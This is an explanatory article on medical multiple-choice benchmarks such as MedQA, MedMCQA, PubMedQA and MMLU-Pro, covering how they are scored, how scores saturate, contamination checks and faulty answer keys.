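# How medical multiple-choice benchmarks become too easy, and what their hard subsets measure: MedQA, MedMCQA, PubMedQA and MMLU-Pro

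## The four question sets and how they are scored

A medical question-answering benchmark is a fixed set of medical questions with recorded answers. Researchers give the questions to a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to generate text, and use the share it answers correctly as a measure of its medical knowledge. Most of these benchmarks are multiple-choice, because a script can then mark thousands of answers without a doctor reading them. Four sets are used often in this work: MedQA, MedMCQA, PubMedQA and the health part of MMLU-Pro. They differ in the kind of questions they contain, the number of options per question and the number of questions, so a score of 80% on one is not equivalent to 80% on another.

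### What the questions look like

Jin, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *What Disease does this Patient Have?*, built MedQA from real and mock medical licensing exam questions from the United States, mainland China and Taiwan. Work in English normally uses only the 12,723 US questions, of which 1,273 form the test split. One question, shortened, describes a 27-year-old man who has had pain on urinating for three days. He recently had unprotected sex on a trip abroad, and his urine contains white blood cells, but a culture grows nothing. The options for the most likely cause are chlamydia, lupus, tuberculosis and syphilis, and the correct answer is chlamydia. A short written patient case followed by a question is called a clinical vignette, and 98 of 100 US questions that the team sampled had that form. The exam questions came with one more wrong option, which the team deleted at random to stay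 within fair-use law. This raised the chance of a correct blind guess from one in five to one in four.

MedMCQA questions average about 13 words, against about 117 in MedQA. Pal, Umapathi and Sankarasubbu (2022), in *MedMCQA*, assembled 193,155 of them from mock tests and two Indian entrance exams for postgraduate medical training, AIIMS PG and NEET PG. A typical question asks which of four nerves is affected in meralgia paraesthetica, a condition that causes numbness and burning on the outer thigh. The answer is the lateral cutaneous nerve of the thigh, and finding it mostly requires recall.

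Pal and colleagues put the AIIMS questions in the test split and the NEET questions in the validation split, which is held out for checking a model during development. The answers to the test split are not public (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026, *From Small to Large*), so developers can get a test score only by submitting answers to a leaderboard. Most published MedMCQA scores therefore come from the validation split, but from different portions of it. Rahman, Ahmed and colleagues (2026, *MedLLM*) used all 4,183 questions, Mariya (2026, *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English*) kept the 2,816 with a single-answer label, and Nananukul and Kejriwal used a sample of 1,000.

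PubMedQA tests reading more than memory. Jin, Dhingra and colleagues (2019) collected research articles whose titles are questions and removed the conclusion from each abstract. The task is to answer the title question with yes, no or maybe, using the rest of the abstract. One question is whether giving patients statins before coronary bypass surgery reduces atrial fibrillation afterwards. The abstract reports atrial fibrillation in 16% of the statin group and 33% of the others, and the answer is yes. Two medical doctoral candidates labelled 1,000 questions, one with the conclusion in view and one without, and settled disagreements by discussion. Half of these questions make up the test set.

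MMLU-Pro is a general benchmark with 14 subject areas, one of which is health. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) built it largely from MMLU, an older test with four options per question on which the best models had stopped improving. For the health area, they started with 1,562 MMLU questions and removed 681 that small models found easy. GPT-4-Turbo, a language model from OpenAI, then wrote six more wrong options for each remaining question. Human reviewers removed bad questions, which left 818, and deleted any new option that was actually correct. As a result, 17% of the questions in the whole benchmark have fewer than ten options. One physics question from the paper asks what produces the colours in a soap bubble and offers ten optical terms, of which interference is the correct answer.

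| Set | Source of the questions | What a question asks | Options | Test questions normally used | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (US part) | US licensing exam, real and mock | The diagnosis, treatment or mechanism for a described patient | 4 | 1,273 | 25% |
| MedMCQA | Indian postgraduate entrance exams | Usually a single fact from one of 21 subjects | 4 | 4,183 (validation split) or a part of it | 25% |
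| PubMedQA | Abstracts of published studies | Whether the study's results support a yes, a no or a maybe | 3 | 500 | 33.3% |
| MMLU-Pro, health | MMLU, with added wrong options | A question on medicine or health | Up to 10 | 818 | 10% with ten options, slightly more on average |

### Accuracy, keys and guessing

The answer key of a question is the option that the dataset records as correct, and accuracy is the share of questions on which the model's choice matches the key. A choice that matches the key is usually right, but not always. Pal and colleagues print a question about which amino acid the body turns into xanthurenic acid. The key is tyrosine, but biochemistry textbooks give tryptophan, which was also an option, so the model that chose tyrosine was marked correct. Another of their examples, on the drug of choice for American trypanosomiasis, lists amphotericin as options B, C and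 D, with D as the key, so a model that picked B would have given the same answer and been marked wrong. Both are faulty questions, meaning questions whose key is wrong or outdated, or which are ambiguous, corrupted or missing necessary information.

A scoring script first has to establish which option the model chose, and research groups do this differently. Mariya and the MedLLM team ignore the written answer and take the option to which the model gives the highest probability. Wang and colleagues let the model reason in writing, search the text for a phrase such as "the answer is (C)", and pick an option at random if the search fails. Molavi, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Adapting LLMs for English–Swedish Medical Question Answering*, count an unfinished or malformed answer as wrong. Whether failures are scored by random picks or counted as wrong makes almost no difference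 for a model that reliably ends on a clear letter. For a model that fails to do so on 10% of MedQA questions, random picks would add about 2.5 points compared with counting those answers as wrong.

The chance level is the accuracy expected from random guessing, which is 1/k for a question with k options. When questions differ in their number of options, *A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* (2026) defines it as the mean of 1/k over all of them. For MMLU-Pro as a whole, that mean is about 11%. Someone with no medical knowledge can beat chance by knowing which answer is most often correct. A program that always answers "yes" scores 55.2% on PubMedQA. Mariya found that A is the correct answer to 33.7% of the single-answer questions in MedMCQA's validation split, so always answering A beats chance by almost nine points.

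To compare sets with different numbers of options, one can rescale a score so that guessing counts as 0 and a perfect score as 1. This is accuracy above chance:

(a − c) / (1 − c)

where a is the accuracy and c the chance level. The formula follows from a simple picture of test-taking. Suppose a model knows the answer to a fraction p of the questions and guesses blindly on the rest. It then scores a = p + (1 − p)c, and solving for p gives the expression above.

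MedLLM, a very small medical model trained by Rahman and colleagues, scored 28.1% on MedQA, where chance is 25%. Its chance-corrected score is (0.281 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.041, which would mean it knew about 4% of the answers if it guessed at random on the rest. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0.25 on PubMedQA, 0.33 on MedQA and 0.44 on ten-option questions. A model that does worse than guessing gets a negative score. Rahman and colleagues measured 17.8% on PubMedQA for Mistral, a 7-billion-parameter general model, which corrects to −0.23. One plausible cause is a tendency to answer "maybe", which is the right answer to only 11% of the questions.

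The rescaled score assumes that a model either knows the answer or guesses evenly among all the options. Real models rule out some options and choose among the others, and some choose certain letters more often. One model in Mariya's study chose C for 49% of the MedMCQA questions. On PubMedQA, a model that always answers "yes" gets a rescaled score of 0.33 without reading anything. The rescaled score is therefore useful for putting different sets on one scale, but it is not literally the share of medicine that a model knows.

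### The sampling interval

A test set is a sample. Another 1,273 licensing questions of the same kind would have given the same model a slightly different score, and the sampling interval describes how far this luck of the draw is likely to move it. For an accuracy a on n questions, the usual 95% interval is

a ± 1.96 × √(a(1 − a)/n)

If a model scores 95% on MedQA's 1,273 questions, the standard error is √(0.95 × 0.05 / 1,273), or about 0.0061. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of 1.2 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval is 93.8% to 96.2%.

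If a model scores 50% on 100 questions, the square root of 0.25/100 is 0.05 and the interval is plus or minus 9.8 points, or roughly 40% to 60%. This case is realistic, because Molavi and colleagues list 100 questions for the hard subset of each of the four sets, and o3-mini, an OpenAI model, scored 52.9% on the MedQA subset. Shao, Tang and colleagues (2025) first put the collection together in *Medical Agents Bench for Complex Medical Reasoning*. The interval on 100 questions is eight times as wide as the one on the full MedQA test. The smaller number of questions accounts for a factor of about 3.6, and a further factor of 2.3 arises because sampling error is largest when the score is 50%.

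At an accuracy of 80%, the 95% confidence interval is about ±1.2 percentage points on the 4,183 validation questions of MedMCQA, ±2.7 on the health part of MMLU-Pro and ±3.5 on PubMedQA. When two models are compared, both scores have this uncertainty. According to *evalci* (2026), a paper on a software library for such comparisons, a two-point gap on a few thousand questions is often within the noise. If both models answered the same questions, McNemar's test, which Rahman and colleagues used, gives a more sensitive comparison by using only the questions that exactly one model got right.

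The interval leaves out some other sources of noise. A model that picks its words partly at random can answer the same question differently on a second run, and questions that come in related groups carry less information than the same number of unrelated ones. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) gives corrections for such groups and observes that most question-answering results were still reported without error bars.

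### Three meanings of "saturated"

Researchers call a benchmark saturated in three situations that are easy to confuse. One is when scores are near 100%. MedQA is the clearest case, since the best of the fourteen models that Nananukul and Kejriwal tested in September 2026 scored 94.7%. That leaves fewer than 70 questions on which a better model could improve.

Faulty questions can also cap scores below 100%. If 10% of the answer keys are wrong, a physician who makes no mistakes scores about 90%, and a model at 90% has no real room to improve. A model that scores well above that limit must be reproducing wrong keys, perhaps because the questions were in its training data (contamination) or because it learned the same mistakes from the same books. Wang and colleagues attributed part of the stall on MMLU to faulty questions, writing that the best models had hit a "lower ceiling".

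Scores alone don't show how far wrong labels limit accuracy, so someone has to check the answer keys. The PubMedQA paper estimates that about 1% of its labels are wrong, based on multiplying the two annotators' error rates and halving the product. This treats their errors as independent, but an ambiguous abstract would mislead both annotators, so the true share may well be higher.

The last meaning of "too easy" is that scores no longer rank models. This can happen well below the maximum score. On MMLU, Wang and colleagues found that four quite different models scored between 78% and 82%. All fourteen of Nananukul and Kejriwal's models scored between 74.8% and 81.6% on PubMedQA, where each score is uncertain by about 3.5 points either way, so many of them cannot be told apart. Scores near the maximum can still separate models. If two models scored 95% and 98% on MedQA, their uncertainty intervals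 would not overlap.

A benchmark is saturated when it can no longer rank strong models because their scores bunch near the highest attainable value. That value is 100%, or lower if some questions are faulty.

Researchers often respond to saturation with difficulty filtering. A chosen group of models, the filter pool, answers every question in the full set (the whole test split), and the questions that few of them get right become the hard subset. Wang and colleagues filtered MMLU this way before releasing MMLU-Pro, and Shao and colleagues later filtered all four sets, keeping questions that fewer than half of their models answered correctly.

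## MedQA: from failing the licensing exam to the top of the scale

The best program of 2020 answered 37% of MedQA's 1,273 test questions correctly, and the best models of 2026 answer about 95% correctly. The source of the questions partly determines how much of that gain comes from better medical knowledge and how much from familiarity with the test.

### Where the questions come from

Jin and colleagues copied the US questions from three public exam-preparation websites, MedBullets, AMBOSS and Lecturio. They removed duplicates and randomly divided the rest into 10,178 questions for training, 1,272 for development and 1,273 for the test. Because the split was random, the training and test questions share authors and house style, so tuning a model on the training questions also prepares it for the test. The questions were also openly available online before 2020, so a model trained on text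 from across the web was probably trained on some of them, along with their answers.

In 2020, programs were not generally expected to answer medical questions from memory, so Jin and colleagues supplied 18 English textbooks for their programs to search for relevant paragraphs before choosing an option. Two medical graduates checked a sample of 100 questions against the books and found enough information to answer 88. With the help of the search, BioBERT-Large, a language model further trained on biomedical papers, answered only 36.7% of questions correctly. Keyword search alone, which picks the option whose words best match the textbooks, reached 36.1%.

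The search was the weak point. For 68 of 100 questions, none of the 25 best-matching paragraphs held any useful evidence. In one example, a mother with badly controlled diabetes gives birth, and an hour later the baby is jittery, shakes his arms and legs and turns lethargic. The question is what is wrong with the baby, and the answer is an overgrowth of his insulin-producing cells. The search returned advice on diabetes in pregnancy, which did not link the mother's illness to the baby's.

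### From 37% to 95%

By 2022 the record was 50.3%, set by PubMedGPT, a model trained on biomedical text and then tuned for the task. In *Can large language models reason about medical questions?*, Liévin, Hother and colleagues (2022) beat it with Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code. They showed Codex five worked examples, drew 100 answers to each question and took the most common one. It scored 60.2%, against the 60% that researchers quote as the exam's pass mark. The sampling margin on 1,273 questions at that level is 2.7 points, so the odds that Codex really passed are close to even.

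A year later, GPT-4 scored 86.1% on MedQA and Med-PaLM 2, a medical model from Google, scored 86.5%. *Capabilities of Gemini Models in Medicine* (Saab, Tu et al., 2024) reported 91.1% for Med-Gemini, Google's next medical model. It gave the previous record as 90.2%, which GPT-4 had reached using a set of elaborate prompts called Medprompt.

| Year | System | MedQA accuracy | Accuracy above chance | Reported by |
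|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | BioBERT-Large with textbook search | 36.7% | 0.16 | Jin and colleagues |
| 2022 | PubMedGPT, fine-tuned | 50.3% | 0.34 | Liévin and colleagues |
| 2022 | Codex, vote over 100 answers | 60.2% | 0.47 | Liévin and colleagues |
| 2023 | GPT-4 | 86.1% | 0.81 | Liévin and colleagues |
| 2023 | Med-PaLM 2 | 86.5% | 0.82 | Liévin and colleagues |
| 2023 | GPT-4 with Medprompt | 90.2% | 0.87 | Saab and colleagues |
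| 2024 | Med-Gemini with web search | 91.1% | 0.88 | Saab and colleagues |
| 2026 | Qwen 3.7 Plus and GPT-5.6 Luna | 94.7% | 0.93 | Nananukul and Kejriwal |

Only the last row of the table is current. Qwen 3.5 9B, a model small enough for a hospital to run on its own machines, now scores 91.9%, more than GPT-4, Med-PaLM 2 or Med-Gemini did. The last gains in the table are small, but they removed most of the remaining errors. GPT-4 missed about 177 of the 1,273 questions in 2023, and the two leaders of 2026 each missed 68.

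Researchers often compare these scores with an expert score of 87%, which is less trustworthy than the model scores. Jin and colleagues deliberately left human results out of their 2020 paper because the best students earn almost full marks while the weakest fail. Saab and colleagues, citing the 2021 journal version, describe an expert evaluation in which participants could consult extra reading material. The 87% is a rough marker of very good performance, and exceeding it does not show that a model outperforms a typical doctor.

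### A leaderboard closes

Vals AI, a company that publishes comparisons of language models, has stopped testing new models on MedQA. According to the notice on its leaderboard, *MedQA* (2026), dated 16 April, it stopped because the benchmark is saturated, with almost all recent models scoring above 95%.

Only 13 of the 95 entries in the company's own table exceed 95%, and several recent models fall short, among them GPT-5.2 (94.13%) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (92.06%). The better reason to close the leaderboard is that its order no longer follows progress. OpenAI's o1, from 2024, still leads with 96.52%, ahead of GPT-5.1 (96.38%) and a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro (96.37%). GPT-5.2 ranks below the older, smaller o3-mini. Only 1.3 points separate the first entry from the thirteenth, and with 2,000 questions, each score has a sampling margin of 0.8 to 0.9 points.

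These figures are not scores on the standard test, partly because Vals AI sampled 2,000 questions from MedQA. The US test split holds only 1,273, so the sample must include some from the parts that developers use for training. Vals AI also had GPT-4o rewrite the questions with racial stereotypes about Black, Hispanic, White, Asian or Indigenous patients, leaving the correct answers unchanged. One altered case describes a tired 71-year-old Black woman as hostile and distrustful of her doctors. The correct answer was a liver enzyme test, but one model chose a vitamin D measurement and cited her skin pigmentation. Vals AI found that o1, which led the table, was one of two models that did significantly worse on the altered questions for all five groups.

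A few leaderboard scores reflect answer format more than medical knowledge. Cohere's Command R+ has 2.65%, far below the 25% expected from guessing, and Vals AI notes that the model struggled to give its answers in the required format and occasionally left out the letter. Llama 4 Maverick has 43.3%, whereas Nananukul and Kejriwal measured 89.9% for it on the standard test. A gap of almost 47 points cannot be a difference in medical knowledge, and the most likely cause is how the answers were read. Other models score about the same on both kinds of test. GPT-4o, for example, has 88.16% on the leaderboard, and Shao and colleagues measured 88.2% on the standard questions.

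### Fourteen models on the standard test

Nananukul and Kejriwal ran a newer comparison of fourteen models in September 2026. They tested a smaller and a larger model from each of six developers (OpenAI, DeepSeek, Qwen, Meta, Mistral and Google). They also added one open model of known size each from OpenAI and Qwen, because those two developers do not disclose the size of their larger models. Every model answered the same 3,076 questions with the same prompt, and with random variation in the models' wording switched off. The questions were the whole MedQA test, the MedMCQA sample of 1,000, the 500 test questions of PubMedQA and 303 cases from MedBullets, a newer set of licensing-style cases written for exam preparation.

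| Model | MedQA accuracy (95% interval) | MedBullets accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 94.7% (93.3–95.8) | 87.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 94.7% (93.3–95.8) | 89.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 94.4% (93.0–95.6) | 87.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 94.0% (92.5–95.1) | 88.4% |
| MedGemma 27B | 92.0% (90.4–93.4) | 82.5% |
| Qwen 3.5 35B | 91.9% (90.3–93.3) | 81.2% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 91.9% (90.3–93.3) | 77.2% |
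| GPT-OSS 120B | 90.6% (88.8–92.1) | 84.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 89.9% (88.1–91.4) | 79.2% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 88.8% (86.9–90.4) | 82.2% |
| MedGemma 4B | 85.5% (83.5–87.4) | 69.3% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 85.3% (83.3–87.1) | 72.3% |
| Ministral 8B | 77.4% (75.0–79.6) | 63.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.5% (64.9–70.0) | 57.4% |

The four leading models are statistically tied. Nine questions separate the first from the fourth, and their confidence intervals overlap. Under McNemar's test, a nine-question lead would be significant only if there were fewer than about twenty questions that just one of the two models answered correctly. Two models with some 70 errors each very probably differ on more than that.

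The roster leaves out Anthropic's models and Google's general Gemini models, so models outside it may score higher than its best, 94.7%. The models it includes vary widely in ability, and MedQA still sorts them into tiers but no longer ranks those in the top tier. All twelve of the main models (the six pairs) answered the same 668 of the 1,273 questions correctly, or 52%. That share cannot exceed the score of the weakest model, Llama 3.1 8B, so it could not have been much higher. Only twelve questions were missed by all twelve models.

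### More knowledge and trained reasoning

Newer models know more medicine, and comparing models of different sizes gives a rough idea of how much this matters, since a larger model can store more facts. On Vals AI's version of the test, Meta's Llama 3.1 scores 62.6% with 8 billion parameters, 84.8% with 70 billion and 88.2% with 405 billion. In Nananukul and Kejriwal's six pairs, the larger model leads by 8.8 points on average. But Qwen 3.5 9B is almost exactly the size of Llama 3.1 8B and beats it by 24 points, so developers have also learned to get much better results from the same number of parameters.

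Looking up facts also helps. When Med-Gemini's sampled answers to a question disagree, the system writes search queries about the disagreement, reads the results and answers again. Saab and colleagues found that repeated rounds of this raised its MedQA score from 87.2% to 91.1%. In 2022, Liévin and colleagues got a much smaller gain from a similar idea. They gave InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model, passages from Wikipedia, and its score rose from 46.0% to 47.3%.

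The other big change is in how models work through a case. Liévin and colleagues tried to get InstructGPT to reason by adding instructions such as "Let's think step by step". It averaged 46.1% with these instructions and 46.0% without them. Its explanations had the form of clinical reasoning but often contained errors. A medical expert who read 50 of them found a faulty reasoning step in 29 of the 34 that ended in a wrong answer, but in only 2 of the 16 that ended in a right one.

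Developers have since trained models to reason before they answer, often by rewarding chains of reasoning that end in correct answers. Shao and colleagues use the term "reasoning models" only for systems trained this way. On Vals AI's leaderboard, OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model, scores 94.83%, compared with 88.16% for GPT-4o, which is not one. o3-mini costs less than half as much per word but takes more than twice as long to respond.

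GPT-4o and o3-mini differ in other ways too, so a fairer comparison uses one model with its reasoning mode on and off. In Vals AI's table, reasoning adds 2.7 points for Claude Opus 4.5, 4.5 for DeepSeek V3.2 and almost 17 for Grok 4 Fast, which scores only 75.4% without it. It makes almost no difference for the September 2025 preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash (91.2% with reasoning, 91.4% without). Trained reasoning explains a large part of the rise for models that were weak without it. Near the top it adds a few points, which is about all that is left to gain.

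### Have the models seen the questions before?

Contamination is a plausible third cause, because MedQA's questions were public before most of these models existed. Developers rarely disclose their training data, so Nananukul and Kejriwal tested for contamination indirectly. They showed each model a question's options without the question and asked it to write the missing question. Another model, Claude Sonnet 5, then judged whether its question had the same meaning as the original. They ran the test on MedQA, MedMCQA and MedBullets, but not on PubMedQA, because its options are always yes, no and maybe.

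Qwen 3.7 Plus rebuilt 26.8% of the questions, GPT-5.6 Luna 25.9% and the weakest model, Llama 3.1 8B, 9.3%. On MedQA alone, Qwen 3.7 Plus rebuilt 30% and GPT-5.6 Luna 29%. Models that rebuild more questions also score higher on the ordinary test (correlation 0.87). Each of the twelve models does better on the questions it can rebuild than on those it cannot, by 7.4 points on average (88.4% against 81.0%).

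A model can rebuild a question from its answer options without having seen it, even though the result looks like memory. Saab and colleagues print a MedQA question with the options haemophilia A, lupus anticoagulant, protein C deficiency and von Willebrand disease. A blood specialist who had never read it would guess that it describes a patient who bleeds too easily and asks for the cause. The guess would be correct, as the patient is a 20-year-old woman with heavy periods and easy bruising. A model that knows more medicine will guess more questions this way and answer more of them correctly, which is enough to produce the correlation.

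Nananukul and Kejriwal argue that memory does not account for most of the score. The questions that a model could not rebuild make up between 73% and 91% of the total, and accuracy on them stays close to the model's overall accuracy. Qwen 3.7 Plus, for example, scores 88.0% on these questions and 89.6% overall. The difference is never more than two points for any of the twelve models, so even if the whole advantage on rebuilt questions came from memory, removing it would lower each model's score by no more than that. Memory is also a poor explanation of the larger models' lead, because the larger model of a pair rebuilds the questions that only it answers correctly 6.5 points less often than usual.

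Two further checks tested for recall. In the first, two raters, both runs of Claude Opus 5.5, read 120 rebuilt questions that the judge had accepted. Both rated 107 of them as something a model could have inferred from the options and textbook knowledge, and neither found one that reproduced a distinctive detail of the original. This check is weak because the models that rebuilt the questions had been told not to invent details about the patient. In the second, each model was given the first half of each of 180 questions and had to write the rest. Naming the dataset in the prompt should help a model recall any text it has memorized, but the completions were no closer to the real text with the name than without it.

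Difficulty could still explain the link between rebuilding a question and answering it correctly. An easy question may be easy both to answer and to rebuild from its options, even for a model that has not memorized it. The researchers tested this by comparing different models on the same question. If familiarity helps, models that can rebuild a question should answer it correctly more often than models that cannot. In this comparison, the link disappeared (the odds ratio was 1.07, where 1 means no link), so most of the 7.4 points seems to reflect which questions are easy.

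Results on MedBullets fit this reading. Its cases went online from April 2022, later than MedQA's, and every model scores between 5.5 and 16.2 points lower on them. The models reconstruct MedBullets questions about as often as MedQA questions, so the lower scores may be due to harder cases rather than less exposure.

Neither of these tests can rule out contamination, because a model may have learned from a question that it cannot reproduce. Shao and colleagues make the same caveat about their own check, which gives a model half a question and measures how closely its continuation matches the original. OpenAI's models showed little overlap. Several open models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.3 70B, showed much more, and some reproduced questions from MMLU and MMLU-Pro almost letter for letter. Exposure may therefore matter more for some developers' models than for others, even if it does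 not explain the general rise in scores.

### What eighteen physicians made of the test

A model at 95% is close to the end of the scale only if the answer keys are right. Saab and colleagues had 18 primary care physicians in the United States go through the whole test split, with at least three of them on each question. Each physician worked in two steps:

1. The physician saw the question and its four options, chose every option that seemed appropriate, and noted whether the question referred to something missing, such as a figure or a laboratory result.
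2. The physician then saw the recorded key and could change the answer.

Physicians should answer each question before seeing the key, because someone who already knows the key may not notice that the question is unanswerable without its figure. They should then see the key and have a chance to correct any slip before the question counts as wrongly keyed. Saab and colleagues counted a label error when the physician's final answer still left out the key, and an ambiguous question when it still contained more than one option.

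The researchers combined the raters' votes by drawing random committees of three, a thousand times, and averaging the results. When all three raters had to agree, 3.8% of the questions lacked information, 2.9% had a wrong answer key and 0.7% were ambiguous, for a total of 7.4% of the test, or about 94 questions. Removing these questions raised Med-Gemini's score from 91.1% to 91.8%. When a simple majority was enough, the committees excluded up to 20.9% of the questions, and the score rose to 92.9%.

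These gains are surprisingly small. If the committees removed the 6.7% of questions that lacked information or had a wrong key, the other 93.3%, at an accuracy of 91.8%, would account for 85.6 of Med-Gemini's original 91.1 points. The remaining 5.5 points would have to come from the removed questions, so Med-Gemini would have matched the key on about four in five of the questions that physicians considered faulty. The leaders of 2026 made 68 errors each, so they must also have matched the key on at least 26 of the 94 faulty questions.

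One innocent explanation is that a question may refer to a missing X-ray and still be answerable from the text. Another is that the physicians may have been wrong. They were generalists answering questions from many specialties, nobody told them to consult references, and before they saw the answer key their answers overlapped only about half the time. A less innocent explanation is that models learn the patterns in the question banks, including their errors. Med-Gemini was trained on 10,177 questions from MedQA's training set. The ratings aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

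Of the three faults, only wrong keys necessarily lower a perfect test-taker's score. If 2.9% of the keys are wrong, a model that always gave the medically correct answer would score about 97%. The current leaders, at 94.7%, are about 31 questions short of that. That gap is about twice the sampling margin, so MedQA has room to reliably detect roughly one more improvement.

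## MedMCQA and PubMedQA: two sets whose scores levelled off lower

The leading models miss about one question in twenty on MedQA, but the best models of 2026 still miss about one in seven on MedMCQA and nearly one in five on PubMedQA. These scores have room to improve only if a better model could find the recorded answers to the missed questions. It probably could for many of the MedMCQA questions, but there is good reason to doubt that it could for PubMedQA.

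### MedMCQA: thirty years of entrance exams

A licensing exam like the one behind MedQA sets a minimum standard that most candidates meet, but the entrance exams behind MedMCQA have to rank many candidates for few places, and questions about obscure details do this well. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 30 open medical benchmarks, reports that the exam questions date from 1991 to 2022. The 182,822 training questions come from mock tests and online practice series written by medical professionals. A model tuned on MedMCQA is therefore trained on mock questions and tested on real ones, much as a candidate would be.

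The question types that Warner and colleagues list range from recalling a definition to comparing options and doing arithmetic, but most questions depend on a single fact. A model that misreads one clue in a MedQA vignette can often still reach the answer, because the vignette usually holds several clues to the same diagnosis, whereas a 13-word question lacks those extra clues.

This shows up when models reason before answering. Molavi and colleagues ran six open models with their reasoning mode on and off. On the English questions, reasoning added an average of 7.0 points to MedQA scores but only 3.8 to MedMCQA scores. Nananukul and Kejriwal print the answers of a smaller and a larger Qwen model to one MedMCQA question. Both explanations are fluent, equally long and laid out the same way, but they differ on the one anatomical fact that decides the answer.

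### The scores on both sets

The table shows how scores on both sets have changed over time. The rows up to 2023, the expert scores and the rows for Qwen 3.7 Plus and GPT-5.6 Luna come from Nananukul and Kejriwal, who took the older figures from Liévin and colleagues. The rows for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 come from Molavi and colleagues.

| Year | System | MedMCQA | PubMedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
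| 2022 | Best fine-tuned model | 52.9% | 78.2% |
| 2022 | Codex with five worked examples | 59.7% | 78.2% |
| 2023 | Med-PaLM 2 | 72.3% | 77.4% |
| 2023 | GPT-4 | 73.7% | 81.2% |
| 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 83.7% | 73.0% |
| 2026 | GPT-5.6 Luna | 83.8% | 78.0% |
| 2026 | Qwen 3.7 Plus | 83.8% | 81.6% |
| 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 86.6% | 77.6% |
| – | Quoted expert score | 90% | 78% |

Scores on MedMCQA are lower than on MedQA, but they have not levelled off. GPT-4 missed 26.3% of the questions in 2023 and GPT-5.4 misses 13.4%, so the error rate has roughly halved in three years.

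The two 2026 studies used different portions of the validation split: Nananukul and Kejriwal used 1,000 questions, and Molavi and colleagues used 2,816. The difference in difficulty seems small, because two open OpenAI models that appear in both studies, GPT-OSS 20B and GPT-OSS 120B, each scored only about a point higher on the larger set. Easier questions therefore probably don't fully explain GPT-5.4's 2.8-point lead over the best models in the other study, though the 2.3-point margin of error on the smaller sample leaves some doubt.

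MedMCQA can still rank strong models. GPT-5.4 answered 82 more of the 2,816 questions correctly than Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the 95% intervals of the two scores do not overlap.

### Where the 90% comes from

Nananukul and Kejriwal compare their best MedMCQA score with an expert score of 90% and conclude that models fall 6.2 points short of experts. They took the 90% from Liévin and colleagues and do not explain how it was measured. It appears to come from the MedMCQA paper and to describe the marks of successful candidates in the real exams. If so, it was not measured by giving doctors the questions that the models answered.

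Successful candidates are a small, heavily drilled group, so their 90% is a poor guide to what a typical doctor would score. They also prepare with past papers, which gives them the same kind of advantage that contamination gives a model. And they saw the exam as printed, with its symbols, pictures and complete words, while a model gets the dataset's copy, where some of these are missing.

Damaged questions alone could explain much of the gap between 90% and the best model's score. If one question in twenty were unanswerable as it appears in the dataset, a candidate who got 90% of the intact questions right and guessed on the rest would score 0.95 × 90% + 0.05 × 25%, or 86.8%, close to GPT-5.4's 86.6%. The one-in-twenty rate is an assumption, but a small share of damaged questions is enough to close the gap. The 90% figure is best read as a sign that very good candidates do very well, and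 a model that scores a few points lower may or may not know less than they do.

### What a physician found in MedMCQA

Warner and colleagues had a practising physician read samples from four question sets, including MedMCQA, PubMedQA and MedQA. The physician judged whether each question was clear, whether it gave enough information to answer, and whether the options were clinically correct. The MedQA examples they print are missing a photograph, a heart tracing or a study summary, while the text of the MedMCQA examples is damaged.

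| Question as it stands in MedMCQA | Options | What seems to have gone wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "Which of the following blade angle is appropriate for scaling and root planning" | A, B, C, D | The options are only letters, perhaps labels from a lost drawing |
| "Sho structured primi gravida has height less than" | 140, 145, 150 or 135 cm | "Short" has lost two letters; the question is about women in a first pregnancy |
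| "Blockers are indicated in" | Phobia, schizophrenia, anxiety, mania | A Greek letter has probably dropped out of "β-blockers" |
| "Concentration of tropicamide:" | 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 | The units are missing; these may once have been 1% to 4% |
| "HIV can -" | Cross the blood-brain barrier, RNA virus, and two others | The stem does not fit the options, and at least two of them are true of HIV |

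The physician could not tell what the questions about pregnancy and tropicamide (eye drops that widen the pupil) were asking. The third column is mostly inference, but the errors look mechanical. Copying or converting text can drop a Greek letter or turn a percentage into a decimal, and a proofreader would have caught most of these errors.

Some of these faults lower a model's score more than others. Nobody can work out the blade angle from four bare letters, so a model has to guess unless it has memorized the original question. A doctor might reasonably refuse to answer the tropicamide question, but a model trained on thousands of Indian exam questions can guess that the examiners meant the usual 1% drops. A correct answer to such a question partly reflects familiarity with the exam.

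Some questions have faulty content even though their text is intact. For example, the answer key for the question about xanthurenic acid contradicts the textbooks. Other answers may have become wrong, since some of the exam questions are more than thirty years old and treatment guidelines have changed.

Warner and colleagues give examples of the kinds of fault MedMCQA contains, but they do not report how many questions the physician read or what share was faulty. Nananukul and Kejriwal found that all twelve of their main models missed the same 4.8% of the MedMCQA questions, but that is a poor estimate of the faulty share. If a question's options are meaningless and twelve models guess independently, all twelve miss it only about 3% of the time (0.75 to the twelfth power), so at least one model would get most such questions right. All twelve are much more likely to miss a question with a wrong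 answer key, because good models agree on the medically correct answer.

### PubMedQA: questions from titles, answers from conclusions

Jin, Dhingra and colleagues took PubMedQA's title questions only from articles whose abstracts have labelled sections, including a conclusion. The conclusion is treated as the answer, so a model has to use the other sections, usually the background, methods and results, to predict what the researchers concluded.

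The two annotators summarized each conclusion as "yes", "no" or "maybe". They chose "yes" or "no" when the study's results pointed that way, even if the finding might not hold elsewhere. They chose "maybe" when the article described some conditions under which the answer was yes and others under which it was no, or when the title asked about several things and the answer was yes for only some of them. They dropped a question if they disagreed and could not resolve it by discussion.

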